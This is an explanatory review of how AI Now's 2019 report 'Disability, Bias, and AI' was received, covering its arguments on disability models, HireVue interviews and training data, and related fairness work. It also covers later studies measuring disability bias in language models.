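# The reception of AI Now's "Disability, Bias, and AI" in research and policy

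## What did the report say, and who wrote it?

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), by Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, is a 32-page report on how artificial intelligence can harm disabled people and why researchers who study unfair AI had mostly left them out. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University (NYU) that studies the social effects of AI, published it on 20 November 2019. "AI bias" here means systematic errors or unfair outcomes that fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as when a hiring program marks down women's CVs. By 2019 researchers and journalists had collected many such cases, and much of their work concerned race and gender. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues wrote that disability "has been largely omitted from the AI-bias conversation". The AI Now Institute called this a significant omission, because records of past exclusion end up in the data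 from which AI systems learn.

The authors did not count papers to show the gap, and some research on disability and AI already existed. Their footnotes cite four papers on the subject from a single newsletter issue of October 2019, including one that found that text classifiers rated mentions of disability as more toxic. People who had attended AI Now's workshop that spring co-wrote three of the four.

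### The workshop and the authors

AI Now, the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft held that workshop on 28 March 2019. They invited disability scholars, AI developers and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. The report lists 30 participants: six from AI Now, four from Microsoft, and most of the others from universities. Shari Trewin of IBM had published a paper on AI fairness for disabled people the year before. Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University, who later helped edit the report, had already tested driving software on footage of a wheelchair user.

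The report has eleven authors, and all but Joy Rankin of AI Now appear on the list of participants. Seven worked at NYU, including four at AI Now. One of those four was the lead author, Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute. The other four were Meryl Alper of Northeastern University, Cynthia Bennett of the University of Washington, Sara Hendren of Olin College and Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft Research.

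Microsoft hosted the workshop, Morris and a Microsoft colleague helped to organise it, and Microsoft Research lists "Disability, Bias, and AI" among its own technical reports. Whittaker and colleagues still name the company among the firms that sell AI services, mostly without disclosing to whom, and cite a Microsoft blog post as an example of marketing that is too optimistic about how AI helps disabled people.

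### Two models of disability, and Mills's "assistive pretext"

Hendren and Mara Mills began the workshop by presenting terms from disability studies, the academic field that treats disability as a social, historical and political matter, and the authors turned the presentation into a glossary. Mills is a historian of communication technology who also co-directed the Center for Disability Studies, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's profile *Mara Mills*.

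Its most important entries are two models of disability. On the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder inside a person, and medicine classes as pathological whatever falls outside its standard of a normal body. On the social model, surroundings and attitudes do the disabling. Take a flight of stairs. Someone with the medical model in mind sees a person who cannot climb it, and may set about designing a wheelchair that can. Someone with the social model in mind sees a building without a ramp. (The design strategist Liz Jackson calls the stair-climbing wheelchair a "disability dongle".)

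Whittaker and colleagues rely on the social model throughout, but they concede that scholars have trouble separating it from the medical model in practice, and that strict believers in the social model can play down problems like chronic pain, which removing physical barriers does not cure. The social model also lets them count a harm that is easy to miss under the medical model. In Amazon's warehouses, software sets how much work each person must do in a day to keep their job. Workers there have blamed the pace for chronic injuries, so Whittaker and colleagues argue that the software helps produce disability as well as misjudge it.

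Mills coined the term "assistive pretext". When Mulvin interviewed her in *Talking it Out*, she described disability serving as "a justification for research funding, or the test market" for a technology that ends up with other customers. Her example is the American telephone company AT&T. *On Disability and Cybernetics* (Mills, 2011) recounts that two fathers of deaf children taught by Alexander Graham Bell financed the company's predecessor, and that AT&T's engineers were still working on aids for deaf people decades later. In the 1940s they built the sound spectrograph, a machine that turns speech into a picture, partly as "visual telephony" for deaf people. In New Zealand, the *Wanganui Chronicle* reported in *Deaf Will “See” Voices* (1945) that the device might one day let deaf people see a caller's words. The people demonstrating it admitted that it was not ready for the market.

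Deaf people who learned to read these pictures gave the engineers their best evidence about which features of speech carry information and which a telephone line could drop. Mills argues in *Deaf Jam* (2010) that the engineers then moved on quickly to more profitable uses. Whittaker and colleagues write that AT&T included deaf people in its publicity but "was not in fact invested in serving this population". Mills is a little kinder, since she says the engineers designed the machine both to support deaf people's speech and to make telephone transmission more efficient. Helping deaf people looks like a pretext because of how quickly the engineers moved on. The glossary's other example is the curb cut, a dip in the pavement that planners made for wheelchairs and that people with prams now use too. Wheelchair users still have their curb cuts, so the complaint has to be about developers who drop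 disabled people, not about inventions that spread to other users.

### From missing data to the question of control

If developers train a pedestrian detector on pictures without wheelchairs, it will probably fail to recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians. Whittaker and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car killed in Arizona in 2018 while she was pushing a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Whittaker and colleagues ask whether a wheelchair would have caused the same problem but cannot say, and the case is an analogy rather than evidence about wheelchairs.

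"Disability, Bias, and AI" accepts that collecting the missing pictures can be useful, but argues that this remedy soon reaches its limits for disability. Developers who test for bias usually sort people by one variable and compare the results. For example, they might check whether a face-recognition system recognises lighter and darker faces at equal rates. This requires groups with fairly stable boundaries, but disability covers asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder as well as blindness. Many conditions are invisible, some are rare, and some come and go within a single day. If the social model is right, whether someone is disabled also depends partly on the setting, which a label in a dataset leaves out. Other identities complicate the label too. The historian Douglas Baynton, quoted in the report, argues that people have justified discrimination against other groups by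 attributing disability to them.

"Disability, Bias, and AI" also argues that race and gender are less fixed than bias researchers tend to assume, so disability exposes a weakness the usual method already had. This seems right as an objection to a single "disabled" column in a spreadsheet. The objection is weaker against narrower tests, such as whether a voice assistant understands people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can impair speech. The report cites the failure to understand these speakers as an example of discrimination.

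"Disability, Bias, and AI" then discusses the idea of a norm. A machine-learning system handles a new case by comparing it with patterns in its training data, and a case far from the typical ones is an outlier. More data of the ordinary sort can make the typical pattern weigh more heavily. Treviranus found this when she informally tested improved driving models, which would still have run over her friend, who pushes her wheelchair backwards. The authors conclude that "no amount" of additional data can solve this problem. One informal test is weak evidence for so strong a claim. Enough footage of people who travel backwards ought to help a model recognise them, although such footage is hard to get.

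People also have to adapt to the norm once an institution relies on it. Karen Nakamura, a disability scholar at Berkeley who attended the workshop, writes of "reverse Turing tests", such as online CAPTCHA puzzles, in which people have to prove to a machine that they are human. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, has turned away disabled workers who could not pass CAPTCHAs. It has also turned away those who worked more slowly than average, because such platforms use speed to weed out spammers.

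"Disability, Bias, and AI" warns that categories of this kind could be hard to undo. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed homosexuality as a disorder from 1952 until 1973, when its publishers gave way to protests by gay activists. A category inside a company's private model would be much harder to challenge, because protesters can't read it as those activists could read the manual's entry.

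Collecting data on disability can also harm the people it describes. Members of a rare-illness cooperative in France pool their medical data in the hope of better care. In the United States, where health insurance often comes with a job, someone who disclosed the same information could lose both. One workshop participant had been unable to buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. Disability may also be inferred without a person choosing to disclose it. For example, researchers have proposed a way to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the movements of a computer mouse. The data may also be poor. Participants described an industry practice in which low-paid online workers label people as "disabled" essentially by guessing. But leaving disabled people out of the data makes systems fail them, so developers risk harming them either way.

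"Disability, Bias, and AI" asks for disabled people to have control over AI as well as be included in it. The slogan of the disability rights movement is "Nothing About Us Without Us", and disabled people have long contributed to technology, including amateur radio and the design of wheelchairs. They have far less opportunity to contribute to AI. Many programming tools do not work with screen readers, the software that reads a display aloud to blind users. Fixing the tools would help only so far, because the authors estimated that about five American companies had the computing power, data and staff to build AI at scale, and those companies decide what the systems are for. The authors do not claim to know how anyone could develop such systems "with, not for" disabled people under those conditions, and they call the question "a troubling provocation".

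### The HireVue example

*Disability, Bias, and AI* illustrates most of this with HireVue, a company that sold AI video interviews to large employers. The software asked candidates questions, filmed their answers and scored the recordings. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*, published a few weeks before the report, lists what went into the score: gestures, pose and lean, tone and cadence, and the content of the answers. Employers used the score to decide which candidates advanced. HireVue built its model of a successful worker from employees whom the firm had already rewarded and promoted. If a firm had promoted few deaf people or stroke survivors, the model would be based on few of their faces or voices.

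Jim Fruchterman, another of the workshop's participants, had made the case against HireVue a year earlier, in a report with Joan Mellea for the organisation Benetech. They wrote that its method "massively discriminates" against many people whose disabilities affect the face or voice, and named deafness, blindness, speech disorders and stroke. Whittaker and colleagues quote this but do not compare disabled candidates' scores with those of other candidates, and HireVue did not open its system to outsiders who could have collected the scores. The charge is therefore a plausible inference from how the product worked. In *Employment, Disabilities, and the Role of Technology*, which introduced the Benetech report, Fruchterman (2018) more cautiously called AI hiring tools in general "almost certainly biased", and he counted the lack of data among the main obstacles to improvement.

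"Disability, Bias, and AI" found no scientific evidence that a person's facial movements or tone of voice reveal how well they will do a job, so it argued that including more deaf people in the training data would not have solved the problem with HireVue's product. Whittaker had already called the product "pseudoscience" in The Washington Post (2019). HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, replied there that such criticism was uninformed and that most AI researchers had a limited understanding of the psychology involved.

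HireVue had also applied, in August 2018, for a patent on detecting disability in interview recordings. ("Disability, Bias, and AI" calls it a patent, but according to Justia's *Patents Assigned to HireVue* it was still an application until February 2022.) The authors describe a neural network that finds patterns of speech, tone and behaviour common to people who identify as disabled, then looks for those patterns in later candidates. The inventors said they aimed to correct disabled people's scores for bias. The authors object that this amounts to diagnosing people without consent, by a method with no scientific basis, and that nothing would stop an employer from using it to reject people instead.

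The abstract of the granted patent describes a somewhat different procedure. The software separates interviewees with a disability from those without, and extracts the features that distinguish them, which the inventors call a "digital fingerprint". It then maps the fingerprint onto the data of a non-disabled interviewee and calculates how this changes that person's job score. This is closer to an audit of the scoring system, because it tests whether the same candidate would have done worse with the speech or expressions of a disabled person. But it still begins by using interview data to identify who has a disability, and the objection about consent applies to that step.

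Rejected candidates would have had trouble proving any of this. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to discriminate based on disability, but to show a pattern, a candidate needs the results of many other candidates, which employers could get but had no reason to share.

### A report that ends in questions

Whittaker and colleagues draw their evidence from published research, from journalism and, in a few places, from what participants remembered. They ran no experiment, and they propose no measure of fairness, draft no law and give developers no procedure for testing, for example, an interview system for bias against deaf applicants. They open with seven sets of questions for researchers and advocates, for instance how people might challenge an automated diagnosis or opt out before a system makes one, and how existing laws on housing discrimination and accessible technology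 might help to hold AI systems to account.

The report ends with more questions, a long reading list and one demand for its own field. It says that researchers on AI bias "cannot simply adopt the ideas and language of disability studies", and that disabled people and others affected by these systems must set the priorities of the debate.

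## How does it differ from other work on disability and AI fairness?

A year before *Disability, Bias, and AI* came out, Trewin (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that researchers had not explored disability discrimination in machine learning. She argued that disability is harder to handle than gender or race because it takes many forms and people are reluctant to disclose it. Whittaker and colleagues give the same reasons, but Trewin also used them to test computer scientists' existing definitions of fairness on a job vacancy, which the later report does not do.

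### Trewin's job vacancy

In the example, 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are disabled. Everyone takes an online test, and an AI system uses the results, the CVs and the application letters to pick 20 people to interview. Five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or a magnifier. The test works badly with these tools, so the five take longer to answer, and the system marks them down for it.

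Keeping disability out of the data, the simplest safeguard, doesn't help here, because the response times are enough to exclude all five even though the system has no record of who uses a screen reader. Computer scientists call this safeguard "fairness through unawareness", and American employers already do something like it, since the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids them to ask applicants about disabilities.

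Group fairness requires that disabled and other applicants get a favourable outcome at roughly equal rates. The employer is interviewing 2% of all applicants, so it should interview one of the 50 disabled applicants and 19 of the other 950. But it can meet this target by choosing one of the 45 disabled applicants who had no trouble with the test, which still leaves the five who did have trouble without a chance of an interview.

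Checking the five separately would not reliably solve the problem because, as Trewin argues, such subgroups rarely contain enough people. If the employer picked the 20 names at random, about 90% of the time none of the five would get an interview. One shortlist without them therefore doesn't prove bias, and it would take the results of many similar vacancies to show a pattern.

The employer would also need to know who is disabled. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applicants who mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in their cover letter got 26% fewer positive replies, although neither condition was likely to affect the work. Applicants who expect this will not disclose a disability. Binns and Kirkham argue in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (2021) that discrimination law and data protection law both treat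 disability differently from other protected characteristics, so it needs its own approach to fairness.

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task get similar outcomes, rather than comparing outcomes between groups, so someone must first define similarity. Trewin suggests using relevant experience and test scores. A screen-reader user with the same score and experience as another applicant should then be just as likely to get an interview. Testers can check this without knowing who is disabled, and Trewin proposes that they keep a set of test cases covering many disabilities and run it through the system.

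Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so it depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure includes the time taken on a test, a slow applicant no longer counts as similar to a fast one, and the system can reject her and still meet the standard. Leaving time out helps only if the scores are sound, and an applicant whose screen reader could not describe a diagram will have lost marks as well as time. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) still prefer individual fairness in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. They give the example of a lender whose data show that disabled people are more often unemployed, and argue that it would still be unfair to treat a disabled applicant who has a job like someone who doesn't.

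Trewin's example of five applicants illustrates well why *Disability, Bias, and AI* objects to sorting people by one variable. That objection applies only to group fairness, because individual fairness does not sort people this way. The report's discussion of HireVue is a better argument against individual fairness, which requires someone to decide what makes two candidates similar. HireVue's customers were in effect letting tone of voice and facial movement count. A system can meet the requirement to treat similar candidates alike even if it should not be scoring their faces at all.

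### A list of likely failures

Morris, who co-wrote the report, also worked on *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), which is much closer to an engineer's checklist. It goes through the main types of AI system and describes which disabled people each might fail. Face recognition might not work for people with Down syndrome, or for blind people who wear dark glasses or don't face the camera. Gesture recognition might fail for someone with a tremor, and its accuracy might vary during the day with tiredness and medication. Many blind listeners find the default speed of synthetic voices too slow, while people with intellectual disabilities may need it slower. Search engines might not cope with dyslexic spelling.

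Guo and colleagues also looked at practices that many of these systems share, such as reporting a single average score. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 99% of words right for 98% of its users and 50% right for the other 2%. If everyone talks about the same amount, its overall accuracy is 98%, an excellent score that hides the people for whom the product is close to useless.

Some of the failures had been documented by 2019. Blind people's photographs are often blurred or badly framed, and object recognisers trained on sighted people's pictures make more errors on them. Guo and colleagues hypothesised many of the others, based on their knowledge of the field and on similar errors that affect other minorities. They explain that they use phrases like "is likely" to mark the uncertainty. Whittaker and colleagues distinguish less clearly between documented and hypothesised failures. They write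 of "countless examples" of systems "known or strongly suspected" to work badly for disabled people, and cite Guo and colleagues in a footnote.

Guo and colleagues meant the list as the first of four steps. Researchers would next test the hypotheses and find out whether existing ways of reducing bias work for disabled people. They would then build public benchmark datasets, so that different teams could run the same tests, and finally develop new models and error measures where the old ones fell short. The paper mostly covers the first step. A research team could still start on this agenda straight away, but probably not on the seven sets of questions in *Disability, Bias, and AI*.

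The checklist deliberately leaves aside whether these systems should be built. Guo and colleagues write that building some of them may be unethical, and that discussing a system does not mean they endorse it.

### Justice instead of fairness

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) address the issue that Guo and colleagues set aside. Bennett, who also co-wrote the AI Now report, and Os Keyes call it "highly dangerous" to centre work on disability and AI on fairness, because a system can treat people equally without changing who has power over them. They want researchers to focus instead on justice, which they think includes repairing past harm and sometimes withholding a technology. They support their argument with two cases from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

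Bennett and Keyes's first case is software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and repetitive behaviour. Developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, and existing diagnoses favour white children assigned male at birth. The software might therefore miss other autistic children and shut them out of support. A fairness researcher would respond by collecting more varied examples, but Bennett and Keyes argue that a more accurate tool would still strengthen psychiatrists' control over who counts as autistic. They also doubt that an earlier diagnosis is always better for the child, since the label has led to harmful therapies and to murders that people described as "mercy killings".

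The case is less one-sided than they make it seem. If a missed diagnosis can keep a girl from getting support, as they say, then software that recognises autism in girls does her some good, whatever one thinks of psychiatrists' power. Perhaps support should not depend on a diagnosis, but changing that will take a long time, and she needs help now.

The second case is software that describes the world to blind people, for example by naming objects or the person they are talking to. Object recognisers often miss household goods common in poor or non-Western homes, and training them on more varied pictures would help. Bennett and Keyes worry instead that an app takes over some of the judgement a blind person uses to interpret what a white cane touches. The app is a commercial product whose workings the user can't inspect, and people tend to trust such products too much. They think developers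 should be as enthusiastic about tools that build on touch and hearing. They also fear that the police will end up using recognition technology that developers justified by its usefulness to blind people.

Bennett and Keyes concede that blind users are the ones observing others here, and so seem to have more control than the children in the first case. According to Guo and colleagues, people with visual impairments have widely adopted such apps, including Microsoft's Seeing AI. This doesn't resolve the worry about surveillance, which affects everyone the camera captures, but it means that someone has to weigh a benefit blind people have chosen against a risk to others. The idea of justice does not settle how to do that. Bennett and Keyes ask researchers to put disabled people who face several kinds of oppression at the centre of their work, but they give no rule for deciding when to withhold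 a tool.

*Disability, Bias, and AI* is closer to this paper than to Trewin's or Guo's, and it quotes the passage on biased autism diagnoses. It mainly adds discussion of the workplace, the history of disability and the few companies able to build large AI systems.

### Would more data help?

The sharpest disagreement seems to be about data. Guo and colleagues want public datasets that include disabled people, while Whittaker and colleagues argue that no amount of extra data can help outliers such as Treviranus's friend, who travels backwards in her wheelchair.

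The first driving models that Treviranus tested all chose to run her friend over. She was told that they were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. The smarter models she tried later chose to do the same "with greater confidence". Treviranus could "only presume" that they had learned how the average wheelchair moves and so predicted that her friend would go the other way. The report's passage gives no details of what the developers changed between the two tests, so more data may not have been the cause.

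Her guess is plausible, though, if the developers had added more data of the same kind. Suppose they start with 10,000 clips of wheelchair users, and in 10 of them the person is travelling backwards. They film another 90,000 clips on ordinary streets and catch 90 more people doing so. A model that expects every wheelchair to go forwards is right 99.9% of the time before and after, and it now has ten times as much evidence for its mistake. (Even this footage may be of some use, because a model can sometimes learn from 100 examples what it could not learn from 10.)

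Suppose the developers instead ask people who travel backwards to help them film 5,000 clips to add to the original 10,000. Backward travel then makes up a third of the data, so a model that always predicts forward motion will be wrong a third of the time, and training will push it towards a better rule. The claim that no amount of data can help is fairly convincing for more of the same data, but not for data that developers gather specifically from the people they have missed. It is also hard to reconcile with the report's own explanation that driverless cars fail because the data lacks wheelchair users, since including them should then help at least somewhat.

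Treviranus herself took a more moderate view in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, which she wrote with Trewin and other colleagues. It appeared two months before the report and describes what is almost certainly the same friend. In it, they advise developers to find or create data on missing groups and to make sure that data from "normative" populations do not overwhelm it.

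Some evidence suggests that targeted data works. After researchers found that prominent face-analysis systems made far more errors on black women than on white men, Trewin reports, IBM rebalanced its training data and cut the gap by an order of magnitude, although the source is IBM's own blog. Black women are a very large group, so examples are easy to find. Deaf speakers are a harder case, and Guo and colleagues write that accurate speech recognition for them had so far come from custom models for particular users. This extreme form of targeted data worked, but it could divide people into those for whom the ordinary product works and those who have to train their own. Separate models can also put their users at risk. Trewin and colleagues point out that software which detects a stutter could be used to send the speaker to a better recogniser, or to help an employer reject them.

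Developers also cannot gather data on everyone. They have to think of a group before they can look for it, and Trewin expects that some individuals will always be unlike anyone in the data. This seems to be the defensible part of the report's claim, but it supports building systems that detect when they are unsure, as Trewin recommends. A car can brake without knowing which way a wheelchair is heading. On this view, the most worrying detail of Treviranus's story is the models' greater confidence. Other safeguards that Trewin and colleagues suggest, such as a human override or a chance to opt out, suit job applications and telephone helplines much better than traffic, where pedestrians never opted in.

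Guo and colleagues want their datasets used for testing as well as training, and *Disability, Bias, and AI* gives little reason to object to that. Treviranus's footage was in effect a one-item benchmark, and it exposed a failure that the developers might otherwise have missed. Public tests might also give rejected job candidates some of the evidence that employers withhold.

The two sides are closer on the dangers of collecting such data. Guo and colleagues ask, without answering, whether researchers may take it from existing online sources, whether combining it could harm people, and whether some people with intellectual disabilities can give informed consent. Trewin and colleagues explain that removing names offers little protection, because the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood is easy to identify. They instead propose data co-operatives, whose members would govern the use of their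 own data and share in the profits. This would give disabled people some of the control that *Disability, Bias, and AI* calls for, but no say over what a company builds with data from elsewhere. The report goes further than Trewin or Guo on that point.

### What Whittaker wrote next

Whittaker continued to write about the power of these companies in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few large firms control, and that this control gives them influence over academic AI research. She compares this to the American military's influence over science during the Cold War. In one of several passages that Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, posted to a mailing list, she attacks "fairness fixits", which treat discrimination as a fault in the code. *Disability, Bias, and AI* had made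 much the same complaint and used disability to show why such fixes fall short. Neither the article's abstract nor the posted passages mention disability, and the only form of inequality Whittaker names there is racial.

*Origin Stories*, a 2023 essay, leaves out disability altogether. In it, Whittaker argues that Charles Babbage, who designed the forerunners of the modern computer, drew on methods of controlling workers that planters had first developed for enslaved people. Planters kept detailed records of enslaved people's work and priced people largely by their expected labour. Babbage recommended similar records for factories, and designed his first calculating engine to take over the work of low-ranking human calculators. Disability would have fitted easily into this history, since the 2019 report says the word "disability" took on its present connotations in the nineteenth century,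 when employers began screening out people they thought inefficient.

Whittaker wrote about corporate power again in a 2024 *Nature* article with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, who was also an author of the 2019 report. They found that making AI systems "open" does not by itself reduce the power of large companies. The abstract, reprinted in the blog post *AI Infrastructure* (2025), does not mention disability. The subject may come up elsewhere in the 2021 or 2024 piece, but it is evidently not a main theme of either. Whittaker's case against concentrated power in these works did not depend on disability.

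Mills, by contrast, had been publishing on deafness and telephone engineering since at least 2010, well before the workshop. Any later work of hers on disability would therefore be weak evidence of the report's effect on its authors.

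## How have researchers used and criticised it?

Researchers tend to cite *Disability, Bias, and AI* in a sentence or two of background. Some cite it for the claim that AI research neglected disability, and others for its argument that AI systems treat departures from a norm as faults. Hardly anyone has criticised it in print. The main attempts to measure disability bias in language models build on other research.

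### What do they cite it for?

*Disability, Bias, and AI (Research Summary)* (Gupta, 2021) summarised the report at length for people who build AI systems. Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that publishes research summaries, raised no objections to the report. He added the example of exam-monitoring software used during the pandemic, which relies on face and emotion recognition and could shut out students who don't fit its norms. He also credited the report with "concrete recommendations", which is generous, since his own summary opens with a list of "key questions" from the report and ends with him still wondering how to teach practitioners to learn from disabled people's work. The institute reprinted the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

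In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) cite the report and a paper by Ali Alkhatib to support their claims that developers build AI within unequal structures of power, that the systems then reinforce those structures, and that an appearance of objectivity hides this.

They then show how different definitions of disability would change a system's design, which the report did not do. Suppose a government agency wants software to help decide who gets disability benefits. Under the medical model, the software would search the applicant's records for diagnoses and impairments. Under the social model, it would look for limits on what the person can do and for barriers around them, and under the relational model, for the support the person needs. If the records contain nothing about people's homes or workplaces, the agency would have to change what it collects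 before anyone could build the social-model version.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues take the social and relational models from the disability scholars Michael Oliver and Alison Kafer, although this looks like an application of the report's glossary. They credit the report only for the point about power.

Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, mention the report in passing, as one of several works on how AI harms disabled people. (Cynthia Bennett co-wrote both.) They studied how a large technology company deals with such harms by interviewing 25 people who work on AI there. One had tried an image generator that produced an angry old man in a wheelchair. Another found that an early model showed too many people with cerebral palsy and in wheelchairs. He traced this to particular training data, but thought intervening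 would be complicated and never tried.

None of these researchers cites the report for Mills's "assistive pretext". Gupta comes closest, since he describes companies that try out a product on disabled people and abandon them once a larger market appears, but he doesn't use the term.

### Disabled people on AI job interviews

The most varied use of the report is in research on its own main example, the video interview that software scores. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, 11 of them in focus groups and eight individually. They cite the report in four places:

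- for how little researchers know about disabled people's experience of AI;
- for the possibility of inferring a disability from data such as mouse movements;
- for the risks to disabled people's privacy;
- for the claim that software which puts numbers on personality and behaviour is itself disabling.

They also cite Trewin and colleagues' 2019 paper in the first and last of these, so they could have made both points without the report.

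Most of the participants' comments fit the report's argument about norms. One expected the software to "dock me points" for autistic traits, such as an unusual tone of voice and trouble looking at a camera. Another, who has dyslexia, found the format very hard because she might not get a chance to correct her answers. Some said they would hide their disability by rehearsing gestures and tone, which is tiring.

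Participants also said that answering recorded questions alone gives them no chance to assess the employer, as they can in an ordinary interview. One woman, who walks with a limp, notices whether the interviewer offers her the lift as well as the stairs. Another participant asks about sick leave, and wouldn't want to work anywhere that has none. A few participants did like being able to do the interview at home and at a time that suited them.

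The study has limits as evidence about the software. Only nine of the 19 participants had taken an AI interview. The researchers showed participants a HireVue marketing video and then explained in stages what such systems measure, so some of the alarm was a response to the researchers' description. Participants were especially worried about automated disability detection. Kameswaran and colleagues write that HireVue has this feature, but their source is the company's patent application, which doesn't establish that HireVue sold it.

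None of the participants who had taken AI interviews had any success with them. But the study did not include non-disabled candidates, and the researchers say they cannot make definitive claims about the effect on anyone's job prospects. The study is good evidence of what these interviews are like for disabled people. The claim that the scores are biased still depends, as in 2019, on inference from how the software works.

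### Similar arguments without a clear debt

Nicholas Tilmes's 2022 article on AI recruitment, which Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite, argues much as the report does that the usual methods of removing bias treat disabled people as more alike than they are. Tilmes accepts that these methods can reduce some disparities but argues that they are not enough. He prefers disability justice, an approach that puts disabled people's leadership and overlapping forms of oppression at the centre. The similarity doesn't show that Tilmes got the argument from the report, because Trewin had written about the variety of disabilities in 2018 and Bennett and Keyes had argued for justice over fairness in 2019.

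The same caution applies to *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, by Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022). They argue that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics, for ethical, legal and technical reasons. One reason they give in their conference slides is that the people around a disabled person seldom share the disability. A deaf child's parents can often hear, for example, whereas a black child usually has black relatives who have faced the same discrimination. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) cite the paper in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, which tests how ChatGPT ranks CVs. According to Moharana and colleagues, ChatGPT ranked better-qualified applicants lower in that test when their CVs mentioned disability.

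Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) take the argument about norms further in *Cripping AI*. They draw on crip theory, a branch of disability scholarship that reclaims a slur to question what counts as a normal body or mind. They object even to some attempts to make AI accessible. For example, developers of sign-language software may test it against hearing interpreters when they could build it on the way deaf people sign. Tang and colleagues also note that personalised systems create extra work for disabled people, who have to supply the data and tune the model. This is a drawback of the custom speech recognisers that work best for deaf speakers.

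### Measuring bias in language models

A separate line of research, which began before the report came out, tests language software directly. *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2019) is one of the four newsletter papers that Whittaker and colleagues cite, and the report drew on its measurements.

Hutchinson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, collected 56 phrases for disabled people and used published guidelines to separate recommended phrases, such as "a blind person", from others, such as "a sight-deficient person". They took ordinary English sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and recorded how two models' scores changed. The first model was Perspective API, which helps websites moderate comments by rating their toxicity from 0 to 1.

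On average, the recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 and the others by 0.057. Both changes are small, and part of the second is justified, since the phrases include "an insane person". The differences are much larger in the paper's short examples. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Such short sentences contain little besides the phrase for the model to score, which probably explains the gap between the examples and the averages. The averages also don't show that some disabilities raised the score more than others, even in recommended wording. A small rise still matters if it takes a harmless comment past the point at which a website flags it.

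The second model rated sentiment, from negative to positive, and showed a similar pattern. Hutchinson and colleagues also had BERT, a widely used language model, fill in the blank in sentences that began with phrases like "a deaf person is". About 15% of its suggestions were negative for a person without a disability, and the share was higher for most of the disability phrases.

The text such models learn from seems to be part of the cause. In a public collection of online comments, human labellers had marked as toxic 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with around 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned homelessness, guns and drugs unusually often. The collection had fewer than 100 comments on each of the other types of disability, so the evidence supports this explanation only for mental illness.

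Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, tested whole answers rather than phrases. They wrote 234 questions on education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, then wrote nine versions of each that mention a type of disability, for a total of 2,106 disability versions. One question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and its matching version asks about children with vision impairments. They put the questions to 21 models and counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the original.

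| What they scored | Pairs in which the disability version did worse, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Tone, from a list of positive and negative words | 50–62% |
| How favourably the answer portrays people | 47–61% |
| Quality, as judged by another AI model | 23–57% |

On quality, the figure was 29% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

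These percentages are less alarming than they look. If the scores differed only by chance, the disability version would still do worse in up to half of the pairs, and the count leaves out the pairs in which it did better. A score based on a word list may also fall just because an answer discusses an impairment. Panda and colleagues also tested average scores, and found a significant drop for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when questions mentioned visual impairment. That model's mistakes are more persuasive than any of the scores. It suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments, and text-to-speech software, which reads text aloud, for people with hearing impairments.

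Panda and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Hutchinson's team when they review earlier research, but do not mention the report. Guo and colleagues had also called for public benchmarks in 2019, so this kind of work had a clear starting point without AI Now.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it both measures bias and uses the report. The researchers had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Some candidates were blind, some were autistic and some had cerebral palsy. The researchers also varied gender, nationality and, for jobs in India, caste. They checked the 2,820 conversations for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a candidate's independence or valuing someone only as a token of diversity.

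Of the conversations that mentioned disability, 99.7% contained at least one of these harms. Disabled candidates faced up to 58 times as much harm as candidates with no stated identity. Some of this difference is built into the definitions, since managers can hardly doubt someone's independence "due to their disability" if nobody has mentioned a disability. The definitions are also broad enough that one model's remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone "with the right tools" counts as a harm. The comparison among disabled candidates is more informative. Tokenism and praise for being inspiring rose by 10–51% when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

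Perspective API, which had rated "I am a deaf person" as fairly toxic in 2019, flagged none of these conversations. It seems to react to words that often appear in abuse, and polite condescension contains few of them.

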